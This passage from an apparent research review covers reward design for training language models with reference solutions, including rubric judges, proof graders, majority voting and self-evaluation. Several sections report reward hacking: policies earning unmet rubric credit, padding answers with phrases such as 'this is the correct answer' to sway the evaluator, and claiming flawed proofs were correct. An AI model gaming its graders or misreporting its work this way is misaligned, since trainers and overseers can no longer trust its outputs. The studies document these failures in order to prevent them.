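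On proofs, VeriFree's reward did not lower a 3B Qwen model's perplexity on the reference proofs, which stayed at 3.27. Using log-probability as the reward lowered it to 2.77, but so did fine-tuning on the proofs without any reasoning. With the log-probability reward, the model's reasoning had almost disappeared, shrinking from an average of 226 tokens to about 5, including formatting. A mean-probability reward like RLPR's gave similar results, with a perplexity of 2.78 and 10 tokens of reasoning.

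Kwiatkowski and colleagues found a partial explanation. Before training, the models predicted the reference answer better after short reasoning than after long, so the log-probability reward favoured short reasoning from the start. The reasoning later became longer again on short mathematical answers, presumably because the policy needed it, but not on proofs. Penalties for short reasoning preserved the reasoning but made the predictions worse.

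Short answers don't always prevent this. Zhou and colleagues tried two older methods, JEPO and LaTRO, which use log-probabilities and fine-tune on the reference answer with full weight even when the reasoning is poor. On their general questions, the reasoning shrank to almost nothing and the models ended up worse than before training. On a cleaner set of mathematics problems, both methods worked, though not quite as well as VeriFree. Some of the general questions need little more than recall, such as which hazard class a skull and crossbones stands for. A policy that has learned the fact can give the reference answer a high probability after almost any reasoning, or with no reasoning at all.

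The results on proofs are limited because perplexity measures how well a model predicts one particular proof, not whether it could write a valid one. The loss of reasoning may also be due to too little training compute. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that Tang and colleagues, who developed JEPO, trained about ten times as long and eventually overtook fine-tuning on long answers.

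## How can a worked solution be used to score partial progress?

When every attempt in a group fails, the policy learns nothing from a right-or-wrong reward, even though the attempts may differ a great deal. One attempt at the counting problem might subtract both sets of multiples without correcting for the overlap, while another never subtracts the multiples of 5. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, recommends a graded reward in this situation because it gives failed attempts different scores depending on how close they came to a correct solution.

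A wrong answer can be numerically close to the right one without reflecting much progress. If the correct answer is 400, an attempt that guesses 399 has made less progress than one that gets 300 only because it forgot to add 100. *What Broke & Why* warns that rewarding numerical closeness can reinforce a bad method that happens to land near the answer. A grader with a reference solution can instead look for its steps in the attempt.

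A grader with the reference can confirm both subtractions in the flawed attempt that stops at 300, notice the missing 100, and give the attempt, say, 3 out of 5. Suppose four of eight attempts make this mistake, and the other four are much worse and get 1 out of 5. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the scores are 0.5 and 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.25, so the better attempts have an advantage of +1 and the others −1. Grading with only an answer key would have marked all eight as failures. The policy learns to subtract both sets of multiples, but for now it also learns to write 300, because every token in an attempt shares the same advantage.

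### ExpRL

Xiang, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *ExpRL*, use this kind of score to prepare a model for ordinary reinforcement learning. The policy sees only the problem. A language model acting as judge reads the problem, the attempt and the reference solution, and rates from 1 to 5 how likely the reasoning is to lead to the reference solution. A 3 means that the attempt is on the right track but incomplete or mildly flawed. The judge has instructions not to solve the problem itself or fill in missing steps. The reward is

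s = (score − 1) / 4

In the outcome version, the judge scores the whole attempt, and the trainer compares the attempts at a problem as in GRPO. The process version cuts the attempt into segments and scores each prefix, meaning everything up to the end of a given segment. If s_t is the score after segment t and s_T the score of the complete attempt, the advantages are

A_t = s_t − s_(t−1) for every segment after the first

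A_1 = s_1 − s_T for the first segment

Suppose the flawed attempt has three segments. The first counts the multiples of 2, the second counts the multiples of 5, and the third gives 300 as the answer. If the prefixes ending at these segments score 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the first segment gets 0, the second gets +0.25, and the third, which contains the mistake, gets −0.25.

The rule for the first segment is odd, however. The advantages of an attempt's segments always add up to zero, so if the score rises after the first segment, that segment gets a negative advantage of the same size. A correct attempt with scores of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 gets +0.25 and +0.5 for its later segments but −0.75 for its first, even though the first is sound. Xiang and colleagues chose the rule to stop the first segment from dominating the update, and two other formulas gave broadly similar results. It is also not quite clear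 whether the judge reads a prefix or a single step, because the published instructions for the process version refer to a single step.

In the main experiment, the policy and the judge both started as copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The training set contained mathematics problems that this model had failed in all 64 attempts. The first stage ran for 230 steps, with ten attempts per problem. The second stage ran for 500 steps of GRPO with right-or-wrong reward on problems from the same collections, and used no reference solutions. For comparison, the researchers replaced the first stage with GRPO using right-or-wrong reward, with SFT on the reference solutions, or with self-distillation, in which a copy of the model that sees the reference solution serves as the teacher. The table gives pass@1, the average accuracy of a single attempt, in percent. The last two columns show results on other sets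 of competition problems.

| First stage | AIME 2026, after stage one | AIME 2026, after stage two | HMMT, after stage two | IMO-AnswerBench, after stage two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.7 | 30.3 | 20.1 | 21.8 |
| Self-distillation | 53.9 | 58.4 | 46.1 | 35.2 |
| GRPO | 51.4 | 58.8 | 42.9 | 35.3 |
| ExpRL, outcome | 57.5 | 61.7 | 49.1 | 37.9 |
| ExpRL, process | 57.5 | 63.4 | 48.1 | 35.7 |

The original model scored 51.4% on AIME 2026. A first stage of GRPO left that score unchanged, as expected on problems the model almost never solves. Imitating the human-written solutions sharply lowered the score, and the second stage recovered only part of the loss.

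The lead over GRPO is less certain. An AIME has 30 problems, so 4.7 points is about one and a half problems, and only repeated training runs could show how much of that is luck. The lead is more credible because both versions of ExpRL also beat GRPO on the other three benchmarks, though narrowly in one case. Xiang and colleagues also argue that ExpRL widens the range of problems the policy can solve at all, but the evidence for this is weaker. After stage one, the process version solved 81.1% of the AIME 2026 problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 80.3% for the original model. On AIME 2025, GRPO did better than the process version by this measure.

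In the process version, the model also stopped writing many of the headings that the trainer used to split attempts into segments. The original model wrote these headings in 98.3% of its responses, but after training many responses had one heading or none. An attempt with a single segment has an advantage of exactly zero under the formula above, so the model learns nothing from it. The researchers attribute the loss of headings to the length limit, which gave a reward of 0 to any attempt longer than 16,384 tokens. When they trained a related model without the limit, it kept writing the headings.

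### Does the judge use the reference?

A judge might reward confident, tidy reasoning and ignore the reference. To test this, Xiang and colleagues took a fixed set of attempts and gave the judge the matching reference solution, no reference, or a reference from another problem. The judge makes an error when it scores a correct attempt 3 or less, or an incorrect attempt 4 or 5. The table gives the average of these two error rates for the 4B judge, in percent. Random guessing would give about 50.

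| Reference given to the judge | Mathematics | Science, open questions | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right one | 17.8 | 11.4 | 9.7 |
| None | 39.2 | 25.2 | 8.2 |
| From another problem | 50.4 | 36.7 | 10.0 |

In mathematics, giving the judge the right reference more than halved its errors, while giving it the wrong one made it useless. The judge's size mattered much less above a certain minimum. A 14B judge had an error rate of 18.2% with the right reference, about the same as the 4B judge, but a 0.6B judge had an error rate of 48.6%, about as bad as guessing.

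However, this test only measures how well the judge separates right attempts from wrong ones, while ExpRL depends on ranking attempts that all fail. Because a reference solution includes the final answer, a bare answer key might have produced much of the improvement on this test. For a more direct test of how the judge scores partial progress, the researchers had the policy continue each prefix 32 times and counted how often it succeeded. The judge's scores for the prefixes broadly followed the success rates, but were noisier than its scores for whole attempts.

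The reference made almost no difference on code. The judge can trace a program through the task's example inputs to see whether it works, and a correct program may look nothing like the reference. Partial progress is also harder to recognise, since half a program may not compile. Running the code gives a more reliable verdict than judging with or without the reference. In a further experiment, a 4B judge scored an 8B policy on a mixture of mathematics, science and programming. ExpRL raised the policy's average in mathematics from 15.4% to 31.0%, compared with 24.9% for GRPO. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, GRPO with reward from running the code raised the score from 36.5% to 55.0%, while ExpRL reached only 41.9%. The 8B model could already solve over a third of those programming problems, so right-or-wrong reward probably gave it plenty of useful signal there.

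### Rubrics written from a reference

A single score from 1 to 5 leaves the judge to decide what counts as progress. A rubric defines progress beforehand by listing separate criteria, often with weights. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) points out that this also gives finer rewards, since three yes-or-no criteria allow up to eight different totals, and that independent errors on individual criteria partly cancel out.

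In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a strong language model writes a rubric from each question and its reference answer, with 7.5 criteria on average. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full requirement of 780 units but recommends only 150, because rapid correction is dangerous. The rubric has seven criteria, including the formula, the recommended dose and the reason for a partial correction. Each is labelled essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall to avoid (0.9), and the reward is the weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total weight, here 5.3. An attempt that set out the patient's data and the formula correctly, then recommended all 780 units at once, would satisfy two criteria and earn 1.7/5.3, or 0.32. This score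 is reasonable as a measure of progress, but generous for an answer that recommends a dangerous dose.

The researchers call this sum explicit aggregation. In the implicit version, which did better overall, the judge reads the rubric and gives one overall rating from 1 to 10. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 questions each in medicine and science, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and compared rubrics with two simpler rewards. In Direct-Likert, the judge gives a rating from 1 to 10 without a reference answer, and in Reference-Likert it also sees the reference answer. The implicit rubric reward beat Reference-Likert by a small margin, and it beat Direct-Likert by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

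In a smaller experiment, Gunjal and colleagues separated the effect of the reference from that of the rubric, training on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and testing on 1,000 others. Training with ratings that used neither reference nor rubric gave a score of 23.9%. Adding the reference raised this to 31.7%, and using a rubric written without the reference gave 32.0%. A rubric written from the reference reached 35.9%, slightly above the 34.8% for rubrics written by physicians, while SFT on the expert answers scored only 20.4%. So the reference and the rubric each help, but their benefits partly overlap. However, HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini graded answers in both training and testing, which favours a policy trained to satisfy that judge's interpretation of a rubric. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but doesn't have this problem.

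Other designs tie rubrics more closely to the steps of a solution. *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) has OpenAI's o3 model write full reference solutions, discards those with a wrong final answer, and uses the rest to derive criteria for intermediate results. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), each criterion has its own small reference, which the judge uses to give a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. When a program can do the scoring, the judge only extracts the value and passes it to the program. Proof marking schemes and rubrics drawn from published papers follow broadly the same approach.

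### Key words and style

A judge is slow and can be fooled, so Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, remove it from the training loop. Their method, RLVRR, is meant for open-ended requests, where a good answer has no single final result. Before training, a language model picks out the key points of a reference response and then a few key words for each point, about 15% of the text in all. During training, an ordinary program finds the key words in the attempt and measures how well their order agrees:

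content score = length of longest common subsequence / length of the longer key-word sequence

The longest common subsequence is the longest series of key words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose a reference on why the sky is blue has the key words *sunlight*, *scattering*, *wavelength*, *blue*. An attempt with *sunlight*, *scattering* and *blue*, in that order, scores 3/4. An attempt that repeats the whole list three times scores 4/12, because it contains twelve key words.

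When the researchers removed this denominator and rewarded only the share of key words present, the policy wrote extremely long answers to include them all, and its average score on five benchmarks fell from 31.1 to 17.8. The program still doesn't check whether a sentence is true. For example, the false sentence "Sunlight undergoes little scattering at the short wavelength of blue light" gets full marks because it has all four key words in the right order.

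The second half of the reward scores style, using short Python functions that the language model writes to check whether an attempt resembles the reference in length, formatting and other measurable features. The total reward is the average of the content and style scores. A Qwen2.5-3B base model trained with this reward on 10,000 prompts averaged 31.1 on the open-ended benchmarks. SFT on the same prompts gave 26.7, SFT on ten times as many gave 30.5, and a rubric judge modelled on Rubrics as Rewards gave 28.3. Removing the content score lowered the average to 18.1, and removing the style score lowered it to 28.3. The checks added 0.71% to training time over a reward of random numbers, compared with 6.05% for the rubric judge.

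The method is less useful in mathematics. Training on 10,000 mathematics problems with RLVRR brought the average score on six tests to 51.1, compared with 51.9 using a plain answer key. Matching key words from the solution therefore seems to add nothing when an answer can be checked.

### Faults of rubric rewards, and remedies

A policy can earn rubric credit without meeting the criteria. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7B model on medical and science questions and had three leading models check the training judge's verdicts. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, all three checkers rejected 39% of the newly credited medical criteria at the start of training and 65% by the end. The judge typically gave credit for half of a two-part requirement, for a claim it inferred but the response never made, or for covering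 the right general topic. A stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, made about a seventh as many such errors, and its error rate didn't rise during training, but it made the same kinds of error in nearly the same proportions. Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as their judge, so some of the reward in their training runs may have been undeserved.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a policy that increasingly claimed to satisfy the rubric even when the required derivation was missing. After 600 steps, the rubric no longer distinguished between responses in 41.2% of the groups, because all eight received full credit. The researchers regraded suspicious responses and removed credit when the passage quoted as evidence was absent or was only a heading. *MetaRubric* (2026) tests judges by removing the evidence that a criterion requires and checking whether they still give credit.

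Even with a perfect judge, rubrics would still reward what a response includes far more than they penalize what it should leave out. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the weight in the rubrics they examined was on criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Only 8.6% was on criteria that check for truth or forbid something. Training with the stronger judge made responses longer and increased the number of false claims. When the three leading models compared medical responses, they preferred the trained model's on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but the original model's on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

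Criteria that penalize errors are the obvious remedy, but they are hard to write in advance. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the pitfall criteria made no difference to the HealthBench score, perhaps because the language model's criteria didn't cover the mistakes the policy made. Length is easier to control. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a length penalty kept response length stable, and removing it let responses grow without limit. Rubrics don't always lengthen answers. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that training with its rubrics cut the average medical answer from 683 tokens to 364, but cautions that short answers can involve shortcuts too.

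Another approach, used in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), is to leave out a random 30% to 50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step. All attempts at a prompt are graded on the same selection so that the comparison stays fair. A stronger judge that played no part in training scored the models on separate benchmarks. Late in training, an 8B model trained on science questions averaged 57.4% with half the criteria dropped and 50.4% with the full rubric. In medicine the gain was only about two points.

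Dropout slowed the decline in science but didn't prevent it. The run with the full rubric had peaked at 67.5%, around step 200 of 600, so stopping there would have helped far more than dropout did by the end. The training judge's score kept rising, so it couldn't be used to detect the decline. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no second judge. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is removed. The gap narrows while the policy is learning to do what the rubric asks without seeing it. In all four of their main runs, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of when the three checkers rated the policy highest.

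## What does a reference add over grading without one?

A reference can make a grader more accurate without improving the policy trained on its grades. GRPO uses only the differences between the grades of attempts at the same problem, so a grader that gives every attempt two marks too many trains the policy just as well as an accurate one. Conversely, a grader without a reference may be nearly as accurate on a fixed set of attempts, yet have a weakness that the policy learns to exploit after a few hundred training steps. The accuracy of the grader and the quality of the trained policy therefore need separate tests.

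### Marking proofs with and without a reference

Proofs are hard to grade accurately, because a correct final answer doesn't make a proof valid and many proof problems have no final answer at all. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru et al., 2025) collected 145 problems from six competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and had three models each write a proof for every problem. Five experts marked the 435 proofs from 0 to 7. They used marking schemes that a language model had written from the reference solutions, but also gave credit for valid methods that the schemes didn't mention. When more than one expert marked a proof, their marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

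Six language models then each marked the same proofs with no further material, with only the reference solution, with only the marking scheme, and with both. The table gives the average distance between their marks and the experts'.

| Grader | No further material | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
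| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The reference solution helped all six graders, but the marking scheme helped them more, and five of the six did slightly worse with both than with the scheme alone. The schemes came from reference solutions, so this isn't evidence against references. It suggests that deciding how much each step is worth is a separate difficulty, which remains when the grader has only a solution. The comparison also favored the schemes, because the experts had used the same ones. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a freshly generated scheme, its marks moved further from the experts'.

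Without a reference or marking scheme, every grader was too generous, by 0.9 marks on average for o3 and 2.6 for GPT-4o. For proofs that deserved 0 to 2 marks, o3 gave 1.7 too many on average, but it gave good proofs about 0.8 marks fewer than it did with both materials. These uneven errors are worse for training than a uniform bonus because they make weak and strong proofs harder to tell apart. In another test, graders tried to pick the best of 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. The median of five o3 runs with both materials picked proofs worth 4.14 marks on average, not far below the 4.62 of a perfect choice, while o3 with neither did much worse.

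*RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia et al., 2025) also separates the effect of a reference solution from that of a marking scheme, by comparing three versions of a grader. In the single-step version, Gemini 2.5 Pro gets only the problem and the attempt. In the three-step version, it sorts reference solutions from an online forum by method, finds the group closest to the attempt, and marks the attempt using that group as a reference. The five-step version also breaks the reference into its main ideas and divides seven marks among them. On solutions to 2025 olympiad problems, the average error was 2.32 marks for the single-step version, 2.27 for the three-step version, 1.49 for the five-step version, and 1.26 for the best five-step variant. On 90 solutions to IMO shortlist problems, the errors for the three versions were 1.76, 1.58 and 1.26. Averaging repeated single-step marks brought no consistent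 gain, so extra computation doesn't explain the difference.

An error of 2.32 is worse than the 1.87 that would have come from giving every solution the average mark. The single-step grader recognised complete proofs well, but it almost never gave incomplete ones less than 3, even when the attempt made no progress. A reference may therefore matter most when every attempt fails and the reward has to come from partial progress, as in ExpRL.

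References also help with open-ended requests, where two good responses may have little in common. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how often 11 open models agreed with people about which of two responses was better. Adding a response from GPT-4o as a reference raised average accuracy from 73.7% to 79.1% when the prompt gave detailed instructions on how to use it. With an older prompt that gave little guidance, the same references produced only 74.0%. The weakest judge, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, improved from 61.2% to 69.6%, while a 70-billion-parameter Llama model hardly changed, from 85.6% to 85.9%.

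### Does the policy end up better?

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on problems from MATH and changed only the reward between runs. Their judge is a model of about 26 billion parameters, built by their company, FuturixAI. It reads the problem and the attempt, but not the reference answer, and returns the probability that the final answer is correct. They first calibrated it on 1,024 labelled responses from other models, so that about 80% of the attempts it scores at 0.8 should be right. The method needs some known answers, but not one for each training problem.

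The table gives accuracy in percent after 100 steps. The ordinary judge uses the same underlying language model and calibration procedure but lacks FuturixAI's additional training.

| Reward | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.2 | 11.3 | 9.4 |
| Random | 72.8 | 12.3 | 8.5 |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5 | 12.9 | 10.0 |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8 | 16.5 | 10.8 |
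| Answer key | 76.9 | 14.4 | 13.1 |

Random rewards barely improved the model, so the gains came from the information in the rewards. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, training with the calibrated judge and training with the answer key gave nearly the same results. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.75 points in the key's favour to 1.5 points in the judge's. If the key's true advantage were 1.75 points, the judge would deliver less than two thirds of the key's gain, so the result doesn't establish that the two are equally good.

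The larger gap on AIME 2025, 2.3 points, is less than one problem on a 30-problem test. The judge led by about as much on AIME 2024, so the difference over both years was only 0.1 points. The intervals account for variation in the test problems and sampled answers, but not for variation between training runs, because each reward had a single run.

The runs were also short. At 32 problems per step, 100 steps use 3,200 problems, less than one pass through the 5,584 training problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor found no reward hacking, and the judge's average score stayed slightly below the policy's true accuracy throughout. This is encouraging, but other reference-free rewards have worked well at first and failed later.

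Shi and colleagues trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on open-ended requests. They first fine-tuned each model on 60,000 responses written by DeepSeek-V3. Each model then wrote five responses to each request, compared all ten pairs itself, and was trained on its best and worst responses with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response more probable relative to the other. They did this both with and without showing the model DeepSeek-V3's response while it judged.

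Giving the judge the reference raised scores on AlpacaEval, a test of responses to general instructions, from 67.5% to 73.1% for the Llama model and from 65.1% to 70.0% for the Qwen model, an average gain of 5.3 points. On Arena-Hard, a harder test of the same kind, Llama rose from 53.8% to 58.7% and Qwen from 71.8% to 74.1%, an average gain of 3.6 points. Judging without the reference had already added between 11.6 and 16.3 points to the fine-tuned models' scores, so most of the improvement in this stage didn't depend on the reference. However, the "reference-free" models had also trained on the references in the first stage, and the gap might have been larger against models that hadn't.

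It is also unclear how much of the gain is real improvement. Language models grade both benchmarks and rate DeepSeek-V3 very highly, so a model can score well by learning to resemble its responses. With weaker references from GPT-4o-mini, the Llama model gained 1.8 points on AlpacaEval but 16.6 on Arena-Hard, so the benefit is hard to predict. A separate reward model trained on preference data matched the reference-guided judge on the Llama model without using references in the second stage. References helped most clearly with coding and mathematics.

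### A proof verifier trained on experts' marks

People can find a mistake in a proof without having seen another proof. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier to do the same. It reads a problem, a proof and some general marking rules, lists any faults, and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Experts scored a sample of proofs written by a model, and the verifier trained on the reward

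reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

If a proof deserves 0, this reward gives the verifier full credit for scoring it 0, even if the fault it lists doesn't exist. The researchers therefore had experts rate the verifier's explanations as well, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the listed faults are real and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The explanations' average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. However, these ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had by then been trained to raise them.

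The two models could also label new proofs. The verifier analyses each proof many times, and the meta-verifier discards the faults it judges unconvincing. If the meta-verifier upholds enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If no analysis finds a genuine fault, the proof gets 1. Other proofs go to experts or are left out. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced the experts entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement. But if every analysis misses the mistake in a flawed proof, the proof gets 1, which trains the next verifier to accept that mistake.

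At first, the policy trained on the verifier's scores claimed that its proofs were correct even when the verifier easily found flaws, so Shao and colleagues tied 24% of its reward to assessing its own proofs honestly. Experts judged that the final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. These proofs took a lot of computation. For each problem, the model started with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, then went through up to 16 rounds of revision.

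These results are the best evidence that training can succeed without reference solutions, even where answer keys are useless. They don't show how much references would have added, because no comparison run gave the verifier any. The verifier also depended on another form of outside knowledge, the experts' scores, from which it learned a general standard that it could apply to new problems.

### Agreement among attempts

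A policy can also produce its own reference answers by majority vote among its attempts at each problem. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) rewards attempts that match the majority answer, which can work because the majority is right more often than a single attempt.

Whether it works on a particular problem depends on which answer the policy already favours. *Co-RL* (2026) derives how strongly GRPO pushes a policy towards the correct answer on average. For three attempts and two possible answers, the result simplifies to

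push with an answer key = √2 · p(1 − p)

push with a majority vote = √2 · p(1 − p) · (2p − 1)

where p is the probability that an attempt is correct. If p is 0.6, the majority vote pushes in the right direction with a fifth of the key's strength. If p is 0.4, it pushes just as hard in the wrong direction. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that continued training drives the probability of the most likely answer towards 1, whether or not it is correct. In an experiment with 1,024 attempts, *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that the majority answer never changed over 200 iterations.

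This makes it surprising that majority voting often trains models nearly as well as an answer key. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) attributes this to each update combining many problems. If the wrong votes push the parameters in unrelated directions, they largely cancel out, while the correct votes add up. Reversing a random 30% of the labels from an answer key left the direction of the update unchanged. Rewards that favour the same kind of response on every problem, such as confident answers, did measurably worse. Training with the key still led to higher majority accuracy on new problems, while voting mainly made single attempts more reliable.

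Errors that share a direction can accumulate over longer training. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes the collapse of majority-vote training to this accumulation. Removing the shared direction prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. Larger training sets made the collapse worse, which fits an earlier finding that training was stable on up to 128 problems but led to reward hacking on 512 or more.

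Preserving variety among the attempts seems to help. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) tracked how often the majority answer was right on AIME 2025. This figure rose early and then levelled off with plain voting, but continued to rise with a method that also keeps the attempts varied. *Co-RL* instead takes the label from a second model's majority, so the policy can unlearn a mistake that the other model doesn't share.

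### Self-evaluation

A trainer can also ask the policy whether its answer was right, instead of counting votes. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) had Qwen3-4B-Base solve GSM8K problems, then asked the same model, "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the log-probability of "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, and closely matched the accuracy from training with an answer key across six trials.

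When training continued far beyond this point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to fill its attempts with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the verdicts of four different models didn't prevent the collapse, because the policy found wording that most of them accepted.

Rentschler and Roberts then put the correct answer in the evaluator's prompt for some of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable with the answer in 10% of the prompts and declined only slightly with it in 1%. This isolates the effect of a reference better than most experiments do, because the policy, the evaluator and the problems were otherwise the same. It also suggests a few references can protect the reward even when most problems are graded without one, at least in school arithmetic.

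Self-evaluation can also reward qualities that an answer key misses. In a reading experiment, Rentschler and Roberts combined exact matching with the model's own judgment of whether the passage supported its answer. Accuracy rose from 61.8% to 70.4% on passages that contradict common knowledge, where the model had to follow the text, but fell from 62.1% to 57.0% on ordinary reading questions.

### Could the grader solve the problem itself?

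A reference mainly supplies information that the grader can't work out itself. Almost any current model can count to 400 in the counting problem, so the answer key saves it work but tells it little it couldn't find out. This would explain why references helped Shi and colleagues' weakest judges most, and why ExpRL's judge needed no reference for code it could trace itself. It also makes the success of Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge less surprising, since that judge was about 15 times the size of the policy. They acknowledge that much of the benefit may come from a strong model teaching a weak one.

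They also trained the policy on only the 1,758 problems that it solved in at most three of eight attempts. After 50 steps, the policy trained with the key scored 75.3% on MATH500 and the one trained with the judge scored 74.1%, though the interval for the difference again includes zero. The judge had become overconfident. It gave attempts an average probability of 0.28 of being right, but only 17% were. Its reward, which included some credit for partial progress, averaged 0.73 for correct attempts and 0.41 for wrong ones, compared with 1 and 0 for the key. This may be partly because they had calibrated the judge on easier problems. But it was also overconfident about graduate-level science, where only 76% of the answers it scored above 0.9 were right, compared with 94% on a broader and easier set of questions. The best run on the hard problems used the key to reward correct answers and the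 judge to give partial credit for failures. It reached 75.7%, too small a lead over the key alone to count as an improvement.

Mahdavi and colleagues argue that a grader must do more than solve the problem by some method to give partial credit. A judge that gets a count of 400 by considering last digits may be unable to assess how close an unfinished attempt by subtraction is to succeeding. It has to work out where the attempt's approach leads, and a reference solution that uses the same method can show this.

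Rejecting a bad attempt can take less ability than solving the problem. A grader can spot a division by zero in a proof it could never have written, and the verifier in *DeepSeekMath-V2* relies on this gap between finding faults and writing proofs. But failing to find a fault is good evidence that an attempt is correct only if the grader would probably have found any fault that was there, which is hard to establish for research that nobody can yet check. Being able to solve the problem doesn't always make a grader reliable either. The policy trained by Rentschler and Roberts could solve over 90% of its problems, yet it went on to approve its own wrong answers. It gave each verdict immediately after reading the attempt, without solving the problem again, so persuasive wording could sway it even when it was able to work out the right answer.

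## How much of the solution should the model see while it learns?

When a policy fails every attempt at a problem, grading those attempts against an answer key gives it nothing to learn from, and a weak model fails this way on many problems. In *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained three models with GRPO and counted the problems each model never solved. These made up 40.2% of the training set for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and only 1.3% for the much stronger Qwen3-4B-Instruct, though a harder training set would have raised the latter figure.

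In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) first tried to help Qwen3-4B-Instruct with hard problems without showing it any solutions. They rewarded the model for making its output more random, rewarded pass@k instead of single-attempt accuracy, and mixed in easier problems in the hope that skills would carry over. None of this made more of the hard problems solvable. After training on 256 hard problems alone, the model succeeded in 13.6% of its attempts at them. Adding 256 easy problems cut its success rate on the hard ones to 8.2%, and adding about 1,000 cut it to 2.2%. Qu and colleagues attribute the drop to ray interference, in which reinforcement learning tends to keep improving the model where it already earns reward, at the expense of everything else.

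The trainer can have the policy imitate the reference solution, insert the solution among the policy's own attempts, reveal its opening and let the policy continue, or give the policy a hint drawn from it. These options differ mainly in how much of the training text the policy writes itself.

### Imitating or inserting the reference

Human solutions are often poor texts to imitate because they leave out the search that produced them. The reference for the counting problem is a single line of arithmetic. A model that reasons at length might try a few small cases, subtract the multiples, consider the overlap and check the total, and it needs those habits on the next problem. Qu and colleagues also describe a dilemma over how long to train on the solutions. After several passes, the model memorises them and its attempts hardly vary, so later reinforcement learning has little variation to learn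 from. If training stops earlier, the model writes reliably in neither its own style nor the solutions' style.

In one set of experiments, fine-tuning Qwen3-4B-Instruct on full human solutions lowered its AIME 2025 score from 48.1% to 33.9%. Fine-tuning it on short human openings, each followed by the model's own successful continuation, still lowered the score to 38.1%. The unfamiliar style of human solutions therefore can't be the whole problem, since the model had written most of the text in the second case itself.

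Training on solutions from a stronger model has produced contradictory results. Liao and colleagues fine-tuned three models on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, and all three got worse. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average score on six mathematics tests fell from 65.8% to 41.5%. Wang and colleagues also trained models to imitate DeepSeek-R1 solutions, but pass@12 rose from 38.7% to 53.3% for Qwen3-4B and from 41.3% to 65.3% for Qwen3-8B. They had switched off the models' thinking mode, so these models may have had more to gain from examples of long reasoning. That doesn't explain why the two weaker models in Liao and colleagues' experiment got worse.

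*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (2025) introduces *LUFFY*, which adds a correct solution from a stronger model to the group of the policy's own attempts. When all of those attempts fail, the added solution is the only success in the group, so every one of its tokens receives a large advantage. This is still a form of imitation, but the same update also makes the policy's own failures less likely. The policy mostly imitates early in training, when its responses grow towards the length of the added solutions, and its own attempts become more important later.

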